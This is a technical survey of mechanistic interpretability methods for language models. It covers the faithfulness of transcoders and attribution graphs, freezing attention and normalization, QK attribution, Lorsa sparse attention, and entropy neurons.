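In one Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit, features for known people or questions with known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept those features off, but the graph doesn't show inactive features by default.

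Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active on either. This works when a researcher has a good idea of what to compare. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. The researchers suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed, but this would miss features that two others independently suppress.

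### Do equal outputs mean an equal mechanism?

A transcoder can match an MLP layer's output while computing it differently, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods. Such a transcoder is not mechanistically faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph is therefore first of all an explanation of the substitute. Researchers need other evidence to apply that explanation to the original.

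Some of this evidence comes from changing features in the original model. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". The answer changed as the graph had predicted, which is good evidence for the "Texas" step.

In these experiments, the researchers fix the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and then run the rest of the model. Checking direct effects within the fixed layers is uninformative, because they are calculated from the same decoders and encoders as the graph and so agree with it automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on the model's final output. They also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero had too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features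 capture only part of the mechanism, even when they play the expected role.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the original model and the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded over later layers, especially in the size of the response, so a short step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

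Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model better, but their responses to these changes were, if anything, slightly less faithful. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that matching a model's output more closely also means matching its mechanism more closely.

The Copenhagen prompt shows how a simpler graph can hide a real interaction. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. In the cross-layer version, this interaction disappears because the early features write directly to all the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-layer method is unfaithful here if the original model also contains the interaction.

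### Olah's toy model

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where the right mechanism is known. The original layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For x_i = −2, this gives 0 + 2 = 2. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features, one for positive and one for negative values of each number.

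Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detects p as a whole and outputs p. This solution is sparser than the correct one because it uses one active feature where the original mechanism needs three. But the transcoder had memorized p, while the original layer processes p like any other input.

For example, the feature might have activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write that value to the first three outputs. For p, the activation is 1 and the output is right. But if the third input falls to 0.9, all three outputs fall to 0.9, although the first two should stay at 1, so the transcoder is wrong about which input affects which output.

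The Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty for any difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. The memorized feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. He warns that a transcoder might reduce the penalty in unintended ways, and that superposition probably makes a perfect match undesirable in real models. He asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

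One reason for optimism, according to Olah, is that a per-layer transcoder must reproduce the model's state after every layer, which leaves little room for a method different from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably have to be the same. This constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because features from earlier layers can supply a later layer's output.

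### Turning several steps into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this can happen. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the XORs, and one neuron in the second layer computes the AND of the results.

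A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The transcoder's circuit therefore runs from the inputs straight to the answer, whereas the original network depends on the intermediate results. Per-layer transcoders recovered the second step of the computation.

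The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. If four separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, the lengths sum to 4. At equal activations, and before the tanh levels off, the single early feature incurs half the penalty. Some transcoders instead limit the number of active features, and extra decoders don't count toward that limit.

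Signs of the same bias also appeared in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the cross-layer influence on the answer came from the first two layers.

They also compared explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, so that graph suggested that the model had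 simply memorized the text.

They admit that a function with 16 inputs may be unrepresentative, because a lookup table could be impractical for a more complicated function. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence either, so an intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. However, the steering result makes it unlikely that the verb features are entirely an artifact.

One critic questioned whether the toy example matters, since a single layer could compute the same function. The researchers replied that a transcoder should show how the original model solved the task, not just reproduce its answers. Another critic cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than true and false. That would be a useful test, but the researchers pointed out that two different circuits could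 still agree on every input. The researchers had also proposed penalizing each decoder separately, but someone who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

The larger Qwen transcoder gives the theory mixed support. Zhuo and colleagues found that early layers had more active features than their low error would suggest, with 13.8 in layer 3, while the last layer had only 0.9. But the count peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, so the transcoder had not moved most of the computation to the early layers. The bias seems real, but its strength probably depends on the model and the transcoder's training.

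### Features with the same description

A researcher can also misunderstand a feature that the transcoder has learned correctly. In May 2026, Anthropic described two cross-layer features that both respond to the word "green", promote green-related words and become active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

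The difference became clear from the later features each one influences. The feature that changed the answer leads to features for naming colours, while the other leads mainly to features for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the colour-code feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then tested whether this information helps in general. They used ten groups of three to five similar features, and in each group only one feature affected the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering averages 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most, it scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic presents these results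 as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. Still, the score with only the top-activating texts was close to guessing, and many labels in attribution graphs rely heavily on those texts.

### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers could avoid most questions about the substitute by analyzing the neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier comparisons had underrated neurons because they used the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

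Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the circuits in the original model, so there were no error nodes. They also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state in questions like the Dallas one, and could change the answer by altering them. This shows that such an intermediate step isn't just a product of transcoders, though it doesn't confirm the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a different model.

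Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They examined 13 public per-layer transcoders and counted a feature as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features typically accounted for around half of all feature activity.

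Neuron features also best matched the original computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's Jacobian. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. When the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, neuron features made up most of the features that reappeared at most of the sizes they tried. Olah's point about superposition means that even a good transcoder might score below 1, but it is hard to see how it could explain the other features' score of 0.05.

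Shabalin and Piotrowski briefly examined two small cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They call this result preliminary, but it fits the evidence that connections across layers can be unfaithful.

Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder to interpret over their full range of activation. Transcoder features are also much more specific. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to a text containing the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases as separate features or the transcoder creates the distinction.

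## Holding attention patterns fixed

Transcoders remove only one source of non-linearity. A transcoder feature reads and writes at a single token position, so it can influence a feature at another position only through attention heads, whose attention weights depend on the input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore hold every attention pattern at its value on the prompt before they calculate the edges of an attribution graph. This simplifies the calculation, but the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did.

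### What freezing keeps and what it leaves out

Take a feature s at position j and a later-layer feature t at position i. Through a single head, and leaving normalization aside, s adds

a_s × A_ij × (e_t · W_OV d_s)

to the input of t. Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is its decoder vector, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and A_ij is the head's attention weight. In the full model, A_ij depends on the streams at both positions and, through the softmax, on every other position the head could attend to. Once A_ij is a fixed number, only a_s can vary, and the contributions of different features simply add up. A path through two heads multiplies two fixed weights, so it is linear as well.

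This formula includes the OV circuit as W_OV but omits the QK circuit, whose only role is to produce A_ij. An analysis with frozen patterns therefore covers what information heads move, but not how the QK circuit determines where they move it from. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built graphs with the same scope in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. These graphs are strictly linear for OV circuits and MLP layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same practice to diffusion models, tracing circuits with the attention weights recorded on one input.

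Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens attention scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If, at full weight, the first token's content would add 3 to some logit and the second's would add −1, the head adds 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 1 = 2.52 to that logit.

Removing a feature whose only effect was to raise the first token's score by 2 makes both scores 0 and the weights equal, so the contribution falls to 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The feature was therefore responsible for 1.52 of the original 2.52. An analysis with frozen weights, however, assigns it no effect, because it doesn't change the OV circuit's output. Pruning would then delete it from the graph unless it had an effect by another route.

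Freezing attention can even reverse the sign of a feature's estimated effect. Suppose the same feature also lowers the first token's content from 3.5 to 3. Without the feature, the frozen calculation gives 0.88 × 3.5 − 0.12 = 2.96, so the feature seems to reduce the logit by 0.44. In the real head, removing the feature gives 0.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 = 1.25, so the feature raises the logit by 1.27.

But freezing the attention pattern introduces little error when one token scores much higher than the others. With scores of 10 and 0, removing the first version of the feature leaves 8 and 0, and the contribution changes by about 0.001. The assumption is riskiest when the top scores are close, or when the researcher wants to know what produced the gap between them.

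### Two failures that Anthropic published

Ameisen and colleagues described two prompts on which their graphs leave out the main step. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the logit for "Sally". These edges show that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than "visiting" or "sad". An induction head would select "Sally" because the earlier "Sally" also follows "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues explained that step in a much smaller model in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result could count as a step backwards.

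The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, this answer traces back to the letter "B" and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but the graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945.

Looking further, the researchers found three features that respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter a great deal. The researchers guessed that attention heads attend to the "correct answer" features and retrieve the letter stored alongside them. They also considered that the model might give "B" and "1945" a shared label and use it to attend directly to the letter.

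The second failure is more serious because there was no established account of how a model picks 1945, whereas anyone who knows about induction heads can fill in the missing part of the Sally graph. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". They chose their published case studies from prompts where attention was not central, so the success of those examples doesn't show how often freezing is safe.

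### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to QK circuits. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two residual streams, one at the query position, where the head writes, and one at the key position, which it may attend to. A sparse autoencoder can approximate each stream as a sum of feature vectors v, each multiplied by its activation a. The score then expands into

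score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m a_n (v_mᵀ W_QK v_n) + terms for biases and errors

where m runs over the query's features and n over the key's features. Each term shows how much a pair of features raises or lowers the score, and all the terms together add up to the score exactly. In the worked example, the feature that the frozen analysis overlooked would appear here in one or more pairs that together contribute 2.

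This expansion, which Kamath and colleagues call QK attribution, has many terms. If each position has a hundred active features, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. The researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

They also need to know which heads to examine. An edge in the original graphs adds up every route through the heads between two features, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With twelve heads per layer, there are 169 routes across two layers and more than 370,000 across five.

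Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads side by side but never through a chain of them. The contribution of head h, its head loading, is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) × A^h_ij

for a source feature s and a target feature t. A researcher can take an important edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and then read the pairs of features behind those heads' scores.

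On the Sally prompt, the method found a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores come partly from a general search for names and partly from a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, but only where those heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

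The researchers apparently had to intervene on so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many. Freezing attention hides part of the mechanism from an attribution graph, but it can help expose this self-repair in an experiment.

The earlier step of the circuit, which marks "Sally" as following "Aunt", looks more specific than the previous-token head in the two-layer models. The relevant scores come mostly from "first name" features on "Sally" and "title before a name" features on "Aunt". The title features are also active on words like "Mr."

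Even this account simplifies the computation. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the heads attend to "Sue" for at least two reasons. "Mary" features match features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms between these two kinds of feature are weak, so the two matches contribute independently.

The method also helped explain the answer to the multiple-choice question. The heads that fetch "B" generally tend to attend to correct answers, and this tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and adding them to the tokens of A or C, and they report that the results supported their account.

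The origin of the "correct answer" features was less clear. They seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question itself, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. The analysis explains how the model finds the option marked as correct but leaves much of the marking process unexplained.

### Heads that check statements

The clearest new finding concerns a yes-or-no prompt. Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

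The edges between features did not help much. "Yes" traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features get strong inputs from the word "banana", including from fairly generic noun features. The inputs differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers.

However, the heads carrying the edges were different. One set, which the researchers call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit. Another set, the discordance heads, does so when they don't fit. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" does the reverse. The comparison therefore takes place in the QK circuits, which frozen attention leaves out.

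The researchers then intervened on the prompt about yellow. They strengthened one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature at the position of the colour, but only in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head was enough to change an answer.

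Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to the 5, and their scores depend on a feature for numbers that are five apart. The concordance heads attend more when the sum is right, and the discordance heads attend more when the 5 is replaced by a 6. Here too the researchers found no clear evidence that the model calculates the answer before checking it.

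This is strong evidence that the heads affect the answers on these prompts. Some of this evidence doesn't depend on the choice of features, because the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues call their account preliminary, and it is unknown how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

### What the repair still misses

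QK attribution explains attention scores, but the model uses the weights that the softmax produces from them. In the earlier example, raising the second token's score from 0 to 2 would reduce the first token's weight from 0.88 to 0.5, although the first token's score and all the pairs that contribute to it would stay the same. A full explanation of why a head attended to "Sally" therefore has to cover why it didn't attend to the other words. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those words' scores, but they have to look for the important suppressing effects by hand.

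Position causes a different problem. Many models use rotary embeddings, which make the attention score depend on the positions of the query and key. This positional information isn't in the residual stream, so features of the stream can't account for its effect on the score. Position probably matters for induction. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later Aunt Ruth, the model should usually attend to the more recent name, and the analysis of the Sally prompt doesn't explain how.

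The new graphs also give up an advantage of transcoders. Kamath and colleagues use autoencoders on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried accumulate errors from layer to layer, until error nodes dominate the graph. But these autoencoders don't replace the MLP layers, as transcoders do, so edges through those layers may hold only for one prompt or be impossible to interpret. Researchers have to choose between a graph that is linear through the MLP layers and one that explains attention.

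A researcher with a specific hypothesis can study a QK circuit without a learned dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares keys that match a query in one property with keys that don't, keeping everything else the same. The method averages the products of the query's entries with the key's entries for each group, then subtracts one average from the other. This leaves the part of the query-key comparison that depends on that property, and a standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions involved.

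The first tests of the method used single attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. Exchanging both properties between two keys moved all of the head's attention from one item to the other, while exchanging random directions had much less effect. The method also recovered how many dimensions each property used, as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the properties shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

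In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, some heads pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Lee and colleagues used the method to find directions for semantic categories in these heads. They can also calculate how much of a score the directions leave unexplained. But the researcher has to define the property in advance, so the method is better for testing a guess about the multiple-choice heads than for suggesting one.

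### Attention superposition

All these methods explain the scores of individual heads, so they assume that a head is a sensible unit. This assumption may not hold, because a layer could be in attention superposition, performing more separate attention tasks than it has heads, with some tasks spread over several heads and some heads contributing to several tasks. A head's attention pattern would then mix the reasons for unrelated behaviours, much as a polysemantic neuron's activation mixes unrelated meanings.

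Some heads have several roles. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms and copying. It also cites an attempt to interpret every head in the small GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them, and a toy model in which two heads perform five tasks.

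In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained multi-token transcoders, which use 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another through a fixed mixture of the layer's own attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

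Any added restriction is likely to make a transcoder somewhat worse, so worse performance alone is only weak evidence for superposition. But the single-head features were also harder to understand and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues consider this moderate evidence for superposition and ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

They also found signs that attention tasks extend across layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. But both layers contain clear induction heads, so they may share more than a typical pair of layers.

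Multi-token transcoders help show what information moves and between which positions, but they take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain those patterns any better than a frozen graph can. To explain them, Jermyn and colleagues tried splitting each head's scores into matched pairs of query features and key features. Nearly all the contribution came from about a thousand induction features, including one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. The method could not reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features.

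### Replacing attention with sparse units

The attention equivalent of a transcoder would replace the whole layer, including its QK circuits. Jermyn and colleagues tried this first by training a very wide attention layer to imitate the original. Some of its heads were interpretable, but training problems stopped them from going further.

He and colleagues, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, made more progress with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa layer has thousands of small heads. Each head's OV circuit reads a single direction in the residual stream and writes a single direction, so the output of head h at position i is one number times a fixed vector. That number is

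z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

where w_v is the direction the head reads. At each position, only the heads with the largest values of z write anything. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa computes A with its own queries and keys, and it learns them by imitating the original layer's output.

For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active. Each replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

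Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known heads. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", a task split almost equally between two heads in the original layer. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads. This supports attention superposition, although the evidence depends on the Lorsa heads being the right units.

Lorsa shows in more detail how attention supplies the numbers in arithmetic in Llama. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, the second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions. This resembles the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in the MLP layers, and it suggests that "copies the first number" is too simple a description of the original head.

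Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. He and colleagues scored automatically generated descriptions of both in 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers. Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about the same in fifteen.

The QK circuits remain the weak point. Reducing their dimensions made the imitation much worse, so every 64 heads in Pythia, and every 128 in Llama, share queries and keys. Heads in a group therefore have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they move, which makes it doubtful that anyone can understand them separately. In early attempts, He and colleagues also failed to find Lorsa heads that feed into one another's queries or keys, the kind of connection an induction circuit depends on.

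Most Lorsa heads were also inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, because the outputs of real attention heads occupy only a small part of the available space. When the Lorsa heads started inside that part, with queries and keys copied from the original model, far fewer were inactive and they imitated the original attention layer more closely. This problem has been studied less than its equivalent in MLP layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attention outputs as the least studied of the three main places where researchers train sparse dictionaries, after the residual stream and MLP outputs.

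OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, which replace both attention and MLP layers. In mid-2025, Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced attention-aware graphs on open models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that by April 2026 anyone could generate them for Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia. For each Lorsa head, the graph lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention score, individually and in pairs.

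These graphs explain attention, which Ameisen et al.'s graphs could not, but they explain Lorsa's attention rather than Qwen's. He et al. found that Lorsa's QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones, so a Lorsa head might attend to "Sally" for a reason that plays no part in Qwen. Lin et al.'s announcement gives no figures for how closely the complete replacement matches Qwen's outputs or its responses to interventions. Until someone measures this, the listed features are better treated as hypotheses to test in Qwen itself.

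Another option is to simplify the model's own attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further with a penalty on every connection between tokens, while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. The small GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, far fewer than one per token in each head, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

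Circuits in the sparser models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. The heads behind an edge in an attribution graph were also easier to identify. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. They may be right, but the extra training could also teach a model a new method, so a circuit found in the sparse GPT-2 still needs to be tested in the original.

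## Treating normalization as a constant

Researchers who freeze attention patterns usually freeze normalization too, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs. This fixes a single number at each token position. Every part of the model that writes to the residual stream can change that number, and some neurons affect the output mainly by changing it. Freezing normalization leaves out those effects, though it seems to discard much less than freezing attention patterns does.

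### What folds into the weights

LayerNorm, the kind of normalization in GPT-2, takes a residual stream vector x with d entries and returns

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, with σ = √((1/d) Σ_i (x_i − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns a gain γ and a bias β, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

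Every step of layer normalization except the division by σ folds exactly into the neighbouring weights and biases. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, the gain multiplies each entry by a fixed number, and the bias becomes part of the next layer's bias.

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) notes that after folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm reduce to the same division.

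If we ignore ε, the normalized vector has length √d before the gain, whatever the length of the original. So when one component takes up more of that length, less is left for the others.

The main argument for freezing σ is geometric. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal unless something correlates them. If a component is orthogonal to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, adding it lengthens the stream by only 0.5%. Heimersheim adds that in earlier measurements σ varied little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens.

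### The error in direct logit attribution

The final normalization is the easiest place to test the assumption, because only the unembedding comes after it. Let r be the final residual stream, c the output of one component, and u the direction that the unembedding reads for some token, with the gain folded in. For vectors whose mean is zero, direct logit attribution divides c by the recorded scale:

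DLA(c) = c · u / σ(r)

It approximates the direct effect, which is the change in the logit when c is removed and the scale is recomputed:

DE(c) = r · u / σ(r) − (r − c) · u / σ(r − c)

The attribution of c and the effect of removing it can differ a lot. Take r = (3, 1, −1, −3), c = (3, 0, 0, −3) and u = (1, 1, −1, −1), and ignore ε. The scale σ(r) is √5, or about 2.24, and c · u is 6, so the attribution is 2.68. The full logit is 8/2.24 = 3.58. Without c, the stream is (0, 1, −1, 0), which has a scale of only 0.71, and the logit is 2/0.71 = 2.83. Removing c lowers the logit by just 0.75. The attribution is too high because dividing by the smaller scale amplifies what remains. This amplification can look like self-repair even though no other component has changed its output.

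A component can also affect the logit when its attribution is zero. Let r = (4, 0, −2, −2) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1), with the same u. Then c · u is 0, so the attribution is 0. But including c lowers the logit from 3.58 to 3.27, entirely by enlarging the denominator.

Some algebra gives the size of the error:

DE(c) − DLA(c) = (1 − σ(r)/σ(r − c)) × (r − c) · u / σ(r)

The first factor measures how much removing c changes the scale, and the second is the part of the logit that comes from everything else. The geometric argument therefore has a gap, because a component that changes the scale by only 0.5% still causes an error of about 0.1 if the rest of the stream contributes a logit of 20. Many heads have direct effects no larger than this error.

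In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of text. The average gap between attribution and direct effect was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. This is a large error for such a common method, but it may not carry over to every use. Many circuit analyses attribute the difference between two logits, as in the indirect-object task, and the contribution from the rest of the stream is then often much smaller.

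### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some real neurons do something close to the second example above. Suppose c is at right angles to the directions of all tokens, not just one. Adding it then shrinks every logit by the same 8.7%, which keeps the ranking of the tokens the same but makes the model's prediction less confident. If the top token's logit was 4 higher than that of the only other likely token, the gap shrinks to 3.65, and the top token's probability falls from 98.2% to 97.5%.

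*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. They are named after entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are. It was unclear why training would preserve such large weights if they did almost nothing.

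Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the final normalization scale recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was frozen.

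This works because the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream to almost zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions, which lengthens the residual vector without favouring any token. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

These neurons seem to hedge against confident errors. In one text, GPT-2 small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron reduced the resulting loss. The same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right.

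The neuron also plays a part in induction. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. Disabling the strongest induction head made the neuron much less active, so the head evidently helps to activate it. An analysis of induction with a frozen scale would show the heads promoting the repeated token but would not show the neuron lowering the model's confidence.

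These directions also affect predictions by routes other than the normalization scale. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, reports that the scale accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only about 40% in Pythia. Xu then froze the scale and changed the final residual stream along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, this changed the predictions several times as much as random changes of the same length.

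A direction can matter little across the whole vocabulary and still separate the few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a small change may decide between "cup" and "glass". When Xu recomputed the normalization scale instead of freezing it, the effect relative to random changes rose by at most 21%. Freezing the scale therefore makes little difference when measuring the overall effect of these directions, but it removes most of an entropy neuron's effect in GPT-2.

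Entropy neurons may affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tests prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. It reports that ablating entropy neurons changed whether the model relied on the prompt or on the learned fact, and did so more often than ablating random neurons. Uniformly rescaling the final logits can't change which token ranks highest, so the direct route that Xu measured may be involved.

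### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Researchers can try to produce a model that works without the normalization scale, instead of freezing the scale during an analysis. Heimersheim first did this for GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

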